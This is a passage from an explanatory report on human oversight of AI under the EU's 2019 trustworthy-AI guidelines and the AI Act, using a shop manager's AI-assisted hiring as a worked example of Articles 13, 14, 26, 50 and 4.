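The new question about training is important, and it applies to people in all three forms of oversight, including someone who only decides when to use the system. The question about over-reliance is just as important in the shop, where the most likely failure is that the manager finds the ranking plausible and never thinks of stopping anything.

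A small business would struggle to complete the list. The group recommends a team that might include developers, data scientists, purchasing staff, front-line staff, lawyers and managers. It also recommends outside advice for anyone who cannot answer a question. The shop manager would have to get many of the answers from her provider.

### Sign-off and monitoring

An organisation that fills in the 2020 list has to indicate which forms of oversight apply to its system. It could select human-in-the-loop whether a manager reads every application or just clicks "approve" 500 times. Baum and Laux want to replace this loose language with a test of what would happen without the person.

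Baum and Laux call a person's role constitutive, or human-in-the-loop, if the system could produce no decision without that person's contribution. They call it corrective, or human-on-the-loop, if the system produces decisions by default but a person can prevent, change or override them. Their "gate" requires a person's approval, while their "switch" gives a person a limited time to object. An older scale of automation places the two next to each other, as levels 5 and 6, but Baum and Laux argue that they differ in kind, not just in degree.

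Baum and Laux's definitions do not quite match those in the guidelines. Suppose each of the shop's letters waits ten minutes in the outbox, where the manager can delete it. Under the guidelines she is in the loop, because she can intervene in every cycle. Under Baum and Laux's definition she is on the loop, because the letters go out without her approval. Anyone who claims to have a "human in the loop" should therefore explain whether the system acts when that human does nothing.

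The answer can also differ between parts of the same job. If the manager has to approve the letters but the assistant ranks the applicants by itself, she is necessary only for sending the letters. Her approval of a politely worded refusal doesn't show that anyone checked whether the applicant deserved to be refused.

Baum and Laux argue that a person who can intervene may protect people better than one whose consent is formally required. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", which many read as requiring a person to take part in the decision. Someone who approves everything without looking could satisfy that wording. Article 14 of the AI Act instead requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system, which Baum and Laux interpret as requiring preparation and a real ability to intervene. They also cite Green and Chen's finding that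 algorithmic risk assessments can change people's decisions, and sometimes make them worse or less fair, even when the decision formally requires a person.

In the shop, a colleague who has time to read 60 of the 500 draft refusals and can hold back the whole batch may well protect applicants better than a manager who approves them all unread. The colleague also makes a difference when she finds nothing wrong. Baum and Laux point out that an overseer who watches without intervening leaves the outcome unchanged, but would have corrected a bad decision.

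This is an argument against perfunctory approval, but it does not show that monitoring is generally safer. When the manager is away, a required approval still stops the letters from going out. Monitoring is also hard, because someone who only watches has to stay alert without the involvement that comes from doing the job. Baum and Laux cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 article on the "ironies of automation", which explains how automating a task can make the remaining human work harder while giving people less practice at it.

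Whether the manager approves or monitors, she also needs some independence from the assistant. If she reads only its summaries of the applications, she may agree with the ranking because the summaries leave out whatever would have made her disagree. Baum and Laux warn that long use of a system can have a similar effect, as people come to see a problem in the system's terms. In their example, a hospital doctor's sense of which patients are in danger has gradually adapted to an early-warning system. The doctor can still override the system, but her judgement about when to do so now depends partly on it.

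### The missing threshold

One objection to the guidelines is that a company can ignore them, or claim to follow them while doing very little. When the final assessment list came out, Inside Global Tech's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI* (2020) noted that the list was not mandatory and that no certification scheme yet existed for companies to show they followed it. Companies could also add or leave out questions as they saw fit. The guidelines set no maximum error rate, minimum reviewing time or other figure to separate adequate oversight from inadequate.

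The group replies that no single figure would suit every use. Its draft contrasted a system that recommends songs with one that recommends a critical medical treatment, and concluded that each context needs its own approach. The group also warned against treating the assessment as a box-ticking exercise. Baum and Laux, writing about oversight in general, argue that nobody has an objective standard of what is "safe enough", and that how well oversight works depends on the combination of technology, person and setting.

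In *Establishing the rules for building trustworthy AI*, Floridi calls the guidelines "a clear benchmark" for judging whether people develop AI responsibly, though he was a member of the group that wrote them. The guidelines identify the subjects an organisation has to consider, so a product with no provision for training or against over-reliance plainly falls short. They are much less help in deciding whether a product's provisions are good enough.

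The reply explains why there is no universal threshold, but an organisation can still set its own. The draft included a promise of specific metrics and assessment lists tailored to four uses: healthcare, driving, insurance premiums, and profiling and law enforcement. The 2020 list was still a general one for organisations to adapt. It includes a question about whether they have defined risk metrics and risk levels for each use, but under technical safety rather than oversight.

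The shop could apply that question to its refusals. Suppose the manager would accept at most 1 wrong refusal in 20, which is 24 of the 480. If the assistant has made exactly 24 mistakes, she has about an 80% chance of finding at least one by reading 30 refusals chosen at random, provided she recognises a mistake when she sees it. Finding no mistakes would not prove that the ranking is sound, but finding three or four would be a good reason to hold back the letters. The 1-in-20 limit is her own choice, and she could defend it to an applicant who asks how carefully the shop checked.

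### What this means for a non-expert user

Under the guidelines, the people who develop and deploy the assistant should tell the shop manager about its abilities and limits, explain its results in terms she can follow without being an engineer, and give her tools to question them. The 2020 list implies that she should also be trained if the shop expects her to oversee the assistant. A stop button alone would address only one of the questions on the list.

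Of the three forms of oversight, human-in-command probably requires the least technical skill. The manager can refuse to let the assistant reject people even if she doesn't understand how it works, but she needs to know enough about its weaknesses to see why she might refuse. A provider that advertises the assistant as a complete hiring service makes that decision harder.

She also has to consider the applicants, who have no controls. The 2020 list includes a question about whether the people affected learn that an outcome results from an algorithmic decision. An applicant who knows this has reason to ask for a review, and the shop needs someone who can do it.

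The guidelines are voluntary, so the manager cannot use them to compel her provider or employer to do any of this. She can still use the rule about testing when she decides how much to delegate. If she has neither the time nor the training to judge the ranking, and nobody has tested it on vacancies like hers, she could let the assistant sort the applications but decide herself whom to reject.

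## What the AI Act requires of human oversight

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, the categories subject to its fullest set of requirements. Article 14 sets out what oversight is for and what overseers must be able to do. Article 13 covers what providers must tell deployers, and Article 26 covers whom deployers may choose as overseers. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but these three articles do not apply yet. For AI used in hiring, they will apply from December 2027.

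The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as a high-risk use, along with exam scoring, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery. It is harder to say whether a general-purpose assistant also counts when a shop manager uses it for hiring. We assume for now that her shop has bought software from a provider that sells it for recruitment, and that the software ranks applicants and writes to them.

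The provider can't take this software out of the high-risk category by adding a human reviewer. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 explain that human involvement does not affect a system's classification because it does not change what the system is for. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) also states that there is no human-in-the-loop exemption.

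### What oversight is for

The first paragraph of Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed, including their screens and controls, so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. A provider therefore cannot finish the software first and leave the business using it to work out how to supervise it. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, after that month's amendments to the Act, which did not change the article.

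The second paragraph of Article 14 requires oversight to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, which is a narrower aim than getting good results. If the software marks down career breaks, it may discriminate against women, which is the kind of harm the article is meant to prevent. If it misreads a brilliant salesperson's CV and rejects her, the shop loses a good employee, but perhaps nobody's fundamental rights are at stake.

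The aim covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as the intended use. A provider can surely foresee that a busy manager will approve refusals in bulk, even if the manual tells her to read each one. If this counts as misuse, the provider has to plan for it, for example by letting her approve only a few letters at a time.

Under the second paragraph, oversight is also particularly important where risks persist despite the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. Part of the overseer's job is therefore to deal with faults that the provider could not remove, which may well be the hardest to see.

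### How much oversight, and who supplies it

The third paragraph requires oversight measures to match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context in which people use it. Software that ranks applicants and also sends the refusals is more autonomous than software that only ranks them, so it needs stronger measures, such as a delay before letters go out. In a different context, the same software may need different measures. A shop manager who hires twice a year needs more help from the software than a recruitment agency with a dozen experienced staff.

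The provider can build some oversight measures into the product, where this is technically feasible, and identify others for the deployer to carry out. For example, recruitment software might have a built-in warning beside every CV it could not fully read, and the provider might advise each deployer to have a second person read a sample of the rejected applications.

A provider may use either form or both, so it could leave nearly all the work to its customers by writing in the manual that a qualified person must review every result. Writing this takes the provider little effort, but following it could take the shop manager three working days. Article 14 offers some protection because the measures left to the deployer must be "appropriate" for a deployer to carry out, and three days of extra reading is arguably not appropriate for a small shop.

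Recital 73, part of the Act's introductory text, expands on the article. Where appropriate, oversight measures should ensure that a system has built-in limits it cannot override and responds to its human operator. The system should also help the overseer decide whether, when and how to intervene. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but impose no duties of their own.

### The five abilities

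The fourth paragraph, the most detailed, requires the provider to supply the system in a way that lets the people assigned to oversee it do five things. Sterz and colleagues set four conditions for effective oversight: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The table matches each of the five abilities with the condition it mainly serves.

| Ability in Article 14(4) | Condition it mainly serves | What it could mean in the shop |
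|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor its operation | Epistemic access | The manager knows that the software struggles with scanned CVs and can see when it is refusing most of them |
| (b) Stay aware of automation bias | Epistemic access, and to some extent self-control | She knows that a tidy ranking can sway her, so she reads some applications first |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Epistemic access | She knows that a score of 80 compares an applicant with the others and is not an 80% chance of doing the job well |
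| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Causal power | She invites applicant 312 despite a low score |
| (e) Intervene in the system's operation or stop it, so that it halts in a safe state | Causal power | She halts the letters, and none goes out later |

The stop control is one of five abilities that Article 14 lists, and three of the other four concern what the overseer knows. None of the five addresses fitting intentions, so Article 14 does not guard against a manager who only wants the vacancy filled by Friday, or one who has the same bias as the software. It does little more for self-control, because a person can be well aware of automation bias and still be too tired to resist it.

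The duty to enable monitoring includes detecting "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". In hiring, the worst faults may be invisible in any single case. Refusing one applicant with a career break looks ordinary, even if forty out of forty-two such applicants were refused. To notice the pattern, the manager needs totals as well as individual results, and most users would not know how to produce the totals without help from the software.

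Interpretation is a particular problem with generated text. A fluent sentence written by the software beside each name reads like the reason for the ranking. If it leaves out what the ranking depended on, the manager cannot interpret the ranking correctly. Article 14 takes account of "the interpretation tools and methods available", so the duty seems to become stricter as these improve.

The ability to override is probably the most useful for a non-expert, because it includes deciding not to use the system in any particular situation. It also includes reversing the output, which the manager could hardly do with software that keeps no list of past decisions.

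Two phrases weaken all five duties. The provider has to enable the overseer only "as appropriate and proportionate", so even the stop control is conditional. This makes sense for systems where a sudden halt would be more dangerous than carrying on, but it also lets a provider argue about what a small customer needs. The provider also has to only "enable" oversight, not ensure that anyone carries it out.

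### Two people for biometric identification

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

How much the second person adds depends on how independent the two checks are. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 1 false match in 5. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only 1 in 25. But if the same likeness in a blurred photograph tends to mislead them both, the figure could be close to 1 in 5. The word "separately" suggests that the checks should be independent, though the paragraph does not state whether the second checker may know what the first decided. Under recital 73, the two can work for the same organisation, one of them can be the person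 operating the system, and it can be enough for the system's logs to record each check automatically.

The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, although a false match in these areas can deprive people of their liberty. Separately, Article 26(10) bars police who search for someone in recorded footage from making a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person based solely on the system's output.

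There is no two-person rule for hiring. One manager, if she is competent, trained and authorised, can confirm all 480 refusals.

### What the provider has to tell the overseer

A high-risk system has to come with instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* page lists what they must contain, including:

- the system's intended purpose;
- the level of accuracy found in testing, and anything known to affect it;
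- foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights;
- when appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups of people;
- where applicable, information that helps deployers to interpret the output;
- the oversight measures, including technical aids to interpretation.

The accuracy figure is useful to the shop manager but easy to misread. If the software classified 94% of applications correctly in the provider's tests, she could expect about 30 mistakes in 500, provided her applicants resemble those in the tests. She couldn't tell from the figure which 30 were wrong, or whether most of them were wrong refusals. The information on particular groups might help more, since she could use it to decide which applications to check first.

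Article 13 requires the instructions to be "accessible and comprehensible to deployers". The deployer is the business, so a manual that the owner's IT consultant understands might satisfy Article 13 even if the manager can't understand it. Article 14(4) partly closes this gap by requiring that the assigned overseer be able to understand the system's capacities and limits. A provider that sells to small shops should therefore write instructions that a shop manager can understand.

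### Who may oversee the system

Deployers must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the second paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

A business that uses high-risk recruitment software must therefore assign someone to oversee it. The shop manager may already be competent, but she would still need training in how the software goes wrong and the authority to invite an applicant it ranked 312th to interview without first persuading the owner.

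The Act does not define "support". It could include technical help, a colleague to consult, and enough time to read the applications. If it includes time, an employer that appoints a well-trained manager but gives her twenty minutes to review 480 refusals would breach Article 26(2). This reading seems right, because training and authority are of little use to someone with too little time.

The paragraph requires only the "necessary" competence and training, so the level can vary with the system. It does not require a degree or certificate, and a person without technical knowledge can therefore qualify.

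The EU relaxed its more general duty on AI literacy in July 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended Article 4 so that providers and deployers of any AI system must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Lawmakers cited the burden on smaller firms as one reason. They left Article 26(2) unchanged, so the stricter rule for the overseers of high-risk systems remains.

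Deployers have other duties that help an overseer correct mistakes. They must keep the system's automatic logs that are under their control for at least six months. They must also tell people when they use a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. If a refused applicant asks for a review, the shop might still have the records needed to carry it out.

### Stopping a run and suspending use

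Article 14(4)(e) covers halting the system while it is running. Article 26(5) requires the deployer to monitor the system as the instructions describe and, in some cases, to suspend its use.

The manager might notice that nearly everyone with a career break has been refused, stop the run and override the ranking for this vacancy. The business must then consider whether the software may present a risk even when used as instructed. If it has reason to think so, it must without undue delay tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the public body that checks products on sale. It must also suspend use of the software, including for the next vacancy.

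The shop needs only a "reason to consider" that a risk may exist before it acts, so it does not have to prove discrimination or find the cause first. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Banks and other financial institutions meet the monitoring duty by following their sector's governance rules.

Authorities can also take a system out of use. The Digital Omnibus includes fines, withdrawal from the market and recall among the decisions that the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, can take in the cases it is responsible for. When police use biometric identification to search for a suspect in recorded footage, a judge or administrative authority normally has to authorise it within 48 hours at the latest. If they refuse, the police must stop at once and delete the personal data linked to that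 use.

The applicants cannot order a halt, and neither Article 14 nor Article 26 settles what happens inside the business. The overseer must have authority, but the text does not specify whether she can suspend the software against the owner's wishes. Article 26 also does not specify how quickly her suspicion must reach the person who decides, what evidence would justify using the software again, or what happens to applicants left without an answer in the meantime. An employer could settle most of this in a page of written instructions, and would be wise to write them before the first vacancy.

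### New dates and unfinished standards

The rules were to apply from 2 August 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), an amending regulation published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, education and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU product safety law.

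The lawmakers blamed the delay on missing standards and guidance and on the late creation of national authorities. They also clarified a grace period for older products. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the rules apply, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. A shop that buys recruitment software in 2028 could therefore receive a product that Article 14 does not cover. Providers often revise AI products, which may limit how long the exemption lasts.

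Some products may have different oversight rules. By August 2027, the Commission must specify cases in which sector-specific safety law already offers at least equal protection. In those cases, it may limit particular duties, including those in Articles 13 and 14. The Omnibus also moves AI in machinery out of the Act's direct requirements, and the Commission must add corresponding rules to the EU's machinery regulation by August 2028.

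The standards matter because the word "effectively" is too vague for providers to work from. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has formally recognised, its product is presumed to meet the legal requirement. *Scope and objectives*, the European Commission's set of questions and answers on the Act, calls standards voluntary but "decisive for legal certainty". It also reports that CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies responsible, missed their August 2025 deadline.

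The draft standard on human oversight is prEN 18229-1, which also covers logging and transparency. In May 2026, Data Protection Report listed three draft AI standards as open for public comment, but prEN 18229-1 was not one of them. Most of the other standards were still in preparation. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) reported that a related draft on risk management, prEN 18228, was complete in December 2025, but that the draft's revised scope was still awaiting approval.

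The Commission does not seem to have published guidelines on Article 14 as of late November 2026. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only which systems are high-risk, and that advice on how to comply will follow. The *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, is devoted to Article 14, but it is one national authority's advice.

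The Commission has drafted a template for the fundamental rights impact assessment, which Article 27 requires of certain deployers before they start using a high-risk system. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission is collecting comments on the template until 15 January 2027. The assessment must describe how the deployer will carry out the oversight measures in the provider's instructions. The requirement applies mainly to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and some lenders and insurers, so an ordinary shop would probably never fill in the form.

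### What counts as effective

Until a standard or guidance is published, providers and deployers have to work out for themselves what effective oversight is. Articles 14 and 26 don't set a minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch, a minimum time for each case or a maximum workload. Article 14's only numerical requirement is that two people confirm a biometric match.

Two hypothetical shops use the same software and give their managers the same training course and written authority. In each shop, the software wrongly refuses 24 people. One manager finds 20 of them, and the other, who has less time and a noisier office, finds 4. Both managers had the five abilities, at least on paper. If oversight is judged by the number of mistakes caught, it worked in the first shop and largely failed in the second, but the Act sets no figure that would distinguish the two.

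The word "effectively" still rules out some practices. If the logs show that a manager approved 480 refusals in eight minutes, or one per second, an authority can tell that she did not read them, even without a statutory minimum review time. It is harder to judge a manager who spends forty seconds on each applicant or carefully reviews only one refusal in ten.

The provider has to report the software's accuracy in the instructions for use, but not how accurate the software and the overseer are together. It is the combined result that matters to the applicants. A very accurate system with an inattentive overseer may wrongly refuse fewer people, or more, than a poor system with a diligent one.

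### The criticism that the Act expects too much of people

In *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto argue that the Act presumes overseers with "almost superhuman capacities". Overseers have to monitor, detect, interpret, intervene and decide when to stop, often with systems they do not fully understand. Research has shown that people easily slip into approving automated decisions without scrutiny. Schwemer and Koivisto think the Act does not take this limitation seriously enough, and that oversight may become an "empty shell" as a result.

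Practitioners raised a similar concern in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. One pointed out that people do not always judge AI decisions well, partly because it isn't always clear how a model reached its result.

The criticism is a little too strong, since Article 14 names automation bias and puts the first duty on the provider, who must make the system fit for people to oversee. But listing the abilities overseers should have does not ensure that they have them. A provider might offer a login-screen warning about automation bias as compliance with Article 14(4)(b), and the manager could dismiss it every morning.

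Schwemer and Koivisto also question the rules' assumption that a human decision is safer. People trust other people's judgement because its flaws are familiar, and this trust can protect bad practices just because humans follow them. In the shop, the manager might override the software to favour people who remind her of herself. Article 14 ensures that she can overrule a good recommendation as easily as a bad one, and it does not require anyone to compare the results. Schwemer and Koivisto therefore ask what the benchmark should be, mentioning decision quality and error rates as candidates. They want evidence on the quality and timing of human contributions, and on the expertise behind them, before anyone assumes that they help.

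Splitting these duties between the provider and the shop creates a further weakness. The provider designs the oversight measures before it knows how many applications a shop will receive, and the shop appoints an overseer without having had any say in the design. Both could do roughly what the Act requires and still leave the manager facing 500 applications with tools suited to 50. Apart from the vague duty of "support", neither article makes anyone responsible for matching the workload to what the overseer can handle.

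A defender of the Act can reply, as the 2019 expert group did, that no single figure suits every use. A teacher may have days to reconsider an exam score, while a surgeon working with a robot may have seconds. Article 14(3) therefore ties the measures to risk and context, and more specific rules can come from standards and from the provider's own risk management. Article 9 already requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds they defined beforehand. According to the ETUC newsletter, the draft standard prEN 18228 covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, with explicit attention to vulnerable people.

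This is a good reason not to write one number into the Act, but a weaker reason not to require anyone to measure how well people oversee a system. Article 13 shows how a general law can handle the problem. It requires each provider to state the accuracy level it found in testing, rather than fixing one level for all systems. The same approach would work for oversight. A provider could ask people like the intended overseers to review output containing known mistakes, and report how many they caught. Article 9 may well be broad enough to cover such a test, but it does not clearly require one. Much therefore depends on prEN 18229-1. If it only requires providers to document their oversight measures, a shop will know little more than it does now about whether those measures work.

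### The Act and the 2019 guidelines

The 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* and the checklist that followed already contained many of the ideas in Article 14, including human control, training for overseers and the danger of over-reliance. Article 14 differs from those documents mainly in whom it binds and how anyone can check compliance.

| | 2019 guidelines | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Binding once the rules apply, with penalties for breaches |
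| Addressee | Anyone who develops, deploys or uses AI | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems |
| Test of adequacy | The organisation's own answers to a list of questions | Whether people can "effectively" oversee the system, with authorities and ultimately courts as judges |

The most important change for the shop manager is that the Act is legally binding. Under the guidelines, her employer could answer "no" to the question about training and carry on. From December 2027, an employer that uses high-risk recruitment software and leaves the person overseeing it untrained will be breaking the law, unless the grace period covers the product.

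The guidelines, however, apply to AI of every kind. Recital 27 of the Act recalls their seven principles, which it describes as non-binding, and encourages people to apply them when designing and using AI. It also says the principles should serve as a basis for voluntary codes of conduct. For systems outside the high-risk category, the guidelines may still be the most complete EU statement of what good oversight involves.

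Under the Act, an outside authority can reject a company's claim that its oversight is good enough, which nobody could do under the guidelines. But the authority has to judge that claim using words such as "appropriate" and "proportionate", which are hardly more exact than the "satisfactory degree" of understanding that the guidelines ask for.

The guidelines also require more testing of a system when people are less able to oversee it, a rule that Article 14 does not include. The Act requires both testing and human oversight for high-risk systems, so a provider whose recruitment software tested well must still make it possible for the shop manager to oversee it.

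## How far the rules reach everyday generative AI and its users

Article 14 of the AI Act covers only high-risk systems, so it does not apply to most of what people do with a chat assistant. If the shop manager asks her assistant to draft a window sign or summarise a supplier's contract, nobody has to ensure that she can understand its output, override it or stop it. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* places chatbots in the Act's "limited risk" tier, where the main duty is to tell people they are dealing with AI. Most AI falls into the lowest tier, "minimal risk".

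The tiers depend on what a system is for, not on how much harm a single mistake could do. The shop could lose more money from a contract summary that omits a penalty clause than from a badly ranked applicant. But summarising contracts is not one of the Act's listed high-risk uses, and only a formal amendment can add to that list, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

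Duties under Articles 4, 25 and 50(4) of the AI Act and Article 22 of the GDPR can still apply to an everyday AI assistant, but they mostly concern use at work.

### Private use

The Act's definition of a deployer, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*, excludes anyone who uses an AI system for "a personal non-professional activity". When the manager asks the assistant at home about her own medicines, she has no duties as a deployer, and no employer has to train her for the task. When she uses the same phone and account for work the next morning, the business she works for is a deployer.

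Providers of AI assistants keep their own duties even when the use is private, as Mondaq's *Article 50 EU AI Act* explains. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency of AI-generated content*, providers must design their systems so that people know when they are interacting with AI, and must add machine-readable marks to generated content. Neither measure helps a private user check whether an answer about her medicines is correct.

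The exclusion does not cover a person who publishes a deep fake (a generated or altered image, recording or video that falsely appears authentic) if it can affect matters of public interest.

A job applicant might also use AI, for example by asking an assistant to rewrite her CV for the shop's vacancy. The Commission's draft guidelines leave tools for tailoring a CV outside the high-risk category because the candidate, not the employer, controls them. She has to notice for herself if the assistant drops her evening-class certificate. Stricter rules may apply once the shop uses its own assistant to rank that CV.

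### Hiring with a general-purpose assistant

A system's risk category depends on its intended purpose, which is the use its provider describes in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. A general-purpose assistant has no single purpose, so the European Commission looks at how the provider presents it. If the provider offers it for almost any task and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the assistant counts as high-risk. Banning its use for hiring decisions in the terms of service is not enough to exclude that use if the provider's examples or advertising promote it.

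That would help the manager, because the assistant's provider would have to give her the five abilities in Article 14(4). But a provider can avoid this by clearly excluding hiring in all its materials, and the responsibility may then pass to the shop. Under Article 25(1)(c), anyone who modifies the intended purpose of a system, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk takes on a provider's duties. Data Protection Report reads this as covering an organisation that uses an off-the-shelf generative AI tool for a high-risk purpose, or creates an agent to sift CVs.

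A provider has to manage the product's risks, write detailed technical documentation, declare that the product conforms to the Act, attach the CE mark and register the system in an EU database. The shop would also have to meet Article 14 for an assistant whose model and screens it cannot change. A small business probably could not do this.

It is less clear whether the manager modifies the assistant's purpose by typing one request. The intended purpose is by definition what the provider states, so a user who ignores it could be misusing the system without modifying its purpose. But if Article 25 never covered such use, a business could use a tool for hiring even though its provider had ruled that out, and nobody would owe the applicants a provider's duties. An agent that the shop sets up to process every vacancy fits Article 25's wording better than a single request does. The Commission is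 preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle the matter.

The draft guidelines are more helpful on which hiring tasks count. Where they allow an exemption, the provider must still document why it applies and register the system.

| Task for the assistant | Treatment in the draft guidelines | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rank or score applicants | High-risk | The result influences who gets an interview |
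| Decide which qualifications a job needs and write the description | High-risk | The choice of requirements affects who can succeed |
| Write a job description from duties and requirements a person has set | Exempt | A person has already made the important choices |
| Put information from CVs into a searchable database | Exempt | The system organises the information without judging anyone |
| Arrange interview times | Exempt | The task is purely logistical |
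| Acknowledge receipt of applications | Exempt | The message has no influence on selection |

The manager could not avoid these rules by giving the ranking to one agent and the letters to another. The European Commission treats linked components, including AI agents, as one system if they serve a high-risk purpose together. Ranking applicants also usually involves profiling, which means the automated evaluation of personal aspects such as someone's likely performance at work. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people.

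Approving each letter herself would not help either. In one of the draft's examples, recruiters can review and override a ranking tool's results, but the tool is still high-risk because its scores are a primary input to their decisions. In another, software gives each applicant a risk score after a background check, and a person formally reviews the files, but in practice the score heavily influences who advances. The type of human involvement matters only as evidence that the system's own task is minor, such as sorting documents.

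These guidelines are still a draft, and no final version seems to have appeared by late November 2026. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), dated 12 November, still refers to "draft guidance". Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and intends to adopt the final text by the end of the year. However, SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) finds no formal timetable. The guidelines will not bind the courts even when they are final.

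The high-risk duties do not apply to hiring until 2 December 2027, so the shop has time to choose. It can buy recruitment software from a provider that accepts responsibility for it, or keep its general-purpose assistant for tasks like arranging interviews and have a person judge the applicants. The second option is cheaper to set up but leaves the manager with 500 applications to read.

### Reviewing text before publication

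Under Article 50(4), a deployer that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on a matter of public interest must disclose that AI generated it. The duty does not apply if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, and that only providers that must add machine-readable marks to the output of older systems have until 2 December to comply.

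Unlike the high-risk guidelines, the Commission's guidelines on Article 50 are final. They are dated 20 July and appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 November (European Commission, 2026). They exclude private correspondence, so the shop's refusal letters need no label under this rule. The rule also doesn't cover ordinary product descriptions, but it does cover claims about health, consumer safety or sustainability.

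Suppose the shop sells bicycle helmets, and the manager has the assistant write a web article on how to tell whether a child's helmet is still safe. She has to label the article unless someone reviews it properly. The guidelines define human review as a deliberate examination of the content's substance by someone with "relevant knowledge and professional judgement" of the subject, who must at least check the facts.

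It is therefore not enough to correct the spelling, approve the text after a quick look, have a second AI system check the first, or have an editorial policy that nobody applies. If the manager knows helmets well and checks each claim against the manufacturer's instructions, her review probably qualifies. If she then asks the assistant to cut the article by half, she would have to review the shorter version too, because the exception no longer applies once AI makes a substantive change after the review.

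The alternative to human review is editorial control, where someone such as an editor-in-chief has the authority to approve, change or reject the text based on its substance, and uses that authority in practice. In either case, a person or organisation must also hold ultimate legal responsibility for publishing the text. Readers should be able to find that party's identity and contact details easily, for example in the website's terms and conditions.

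For everyday generative AI, the guidelines give the EU's most concrete description of a real review. The reviewer must know the subject and check the facts. Article 14 requires that an overseer can interpret the output correctly, but it does not explicitly require fact-checking. The guidelines accept an AI-supported translation that someone has reviewed, or a public safety warning that an official has approved. They reject articles that another AI system has edited and a person has checked only for grammar.

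But Article 50(4) does not require a review. The shop can publish the helmet article unread if it adds a label. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) points out that a label tells people how content was made, but not whether it is true, who takes responsibility for it or what to do if it is wrong. A parent who reads the labelled article has to judge the safety advice herself, though she may know even less about helmets than the manager.

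The exception also gives little help to a non-expert publisher, who may lack the knowledge to review the text. If the manager has never sold helmets, she should label the article and preferably also ask a knowledgeable colleague to read it. Labelling alone would satisfy Article 50(4), but the colleague's review is more likely than the label to prevent an accident.

A code of practice published on 10 June 2026 offers businesses one way to show that they comply. It is voluntary, according to Mondaq's *The EU's New AI Transparency Rules*. If the European Commission formally assesses the code as adequate, the authorities will focus on whether deployers that signed it are following it. Deployers that do not sign must explain their own measures, for instance by comparing them with the code's, and may receive more requests for information. The Commission also lets deployers use the code to show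 that their human review meets the conditions, although signing does not replace the review. This should help businesses that lack a newsroom's established procedures.

### Training people who use AI at work

Article 4 requires an employer to support the AI literacy of its staff, and of others who operate AI on its behalf, whatever the system's risk level. The manager's employer has this duty even if she uses the assistant only for window signs.

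To reduce administrative burdens, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to replace the literacy duty with encouragement, as Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms* reports. The July 2026 amendment kept the duty, but in a weaker form than the original, which had required employers to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. Some advice to businesses still describes the older, stricter duty.

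A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls the new version an "obligation of means", which means the employer has to make an effort but does not have to achieve a particular result. The shop would fail to comply if it did nothing, but if it runs a session on how the assistant can invent facts, it may have complied even if one employee still believes everything the assistant generates.

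Cuatrecasas notes that the measures should take account of people's technical knowledge. The shop would therefore do better to show the manager three wrong summaries of documents she knows, and ask her to find the mistakes, than to give her a lecture on neural networks. The exercise would teach her what errors look like in her own work and show her employer whether she can spot them.

Training does not give the manager time to check the output or permission to reject it. An employer could teach her to check every contract summary against the original, then assign her too many contracts to do so. Article 26(2) addresses this more directly by requiring that overseers have authority and support, but it applies only to high-risk systems. Private users, customers and job applicants get no training under Article 4.

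### Automated decisions about people

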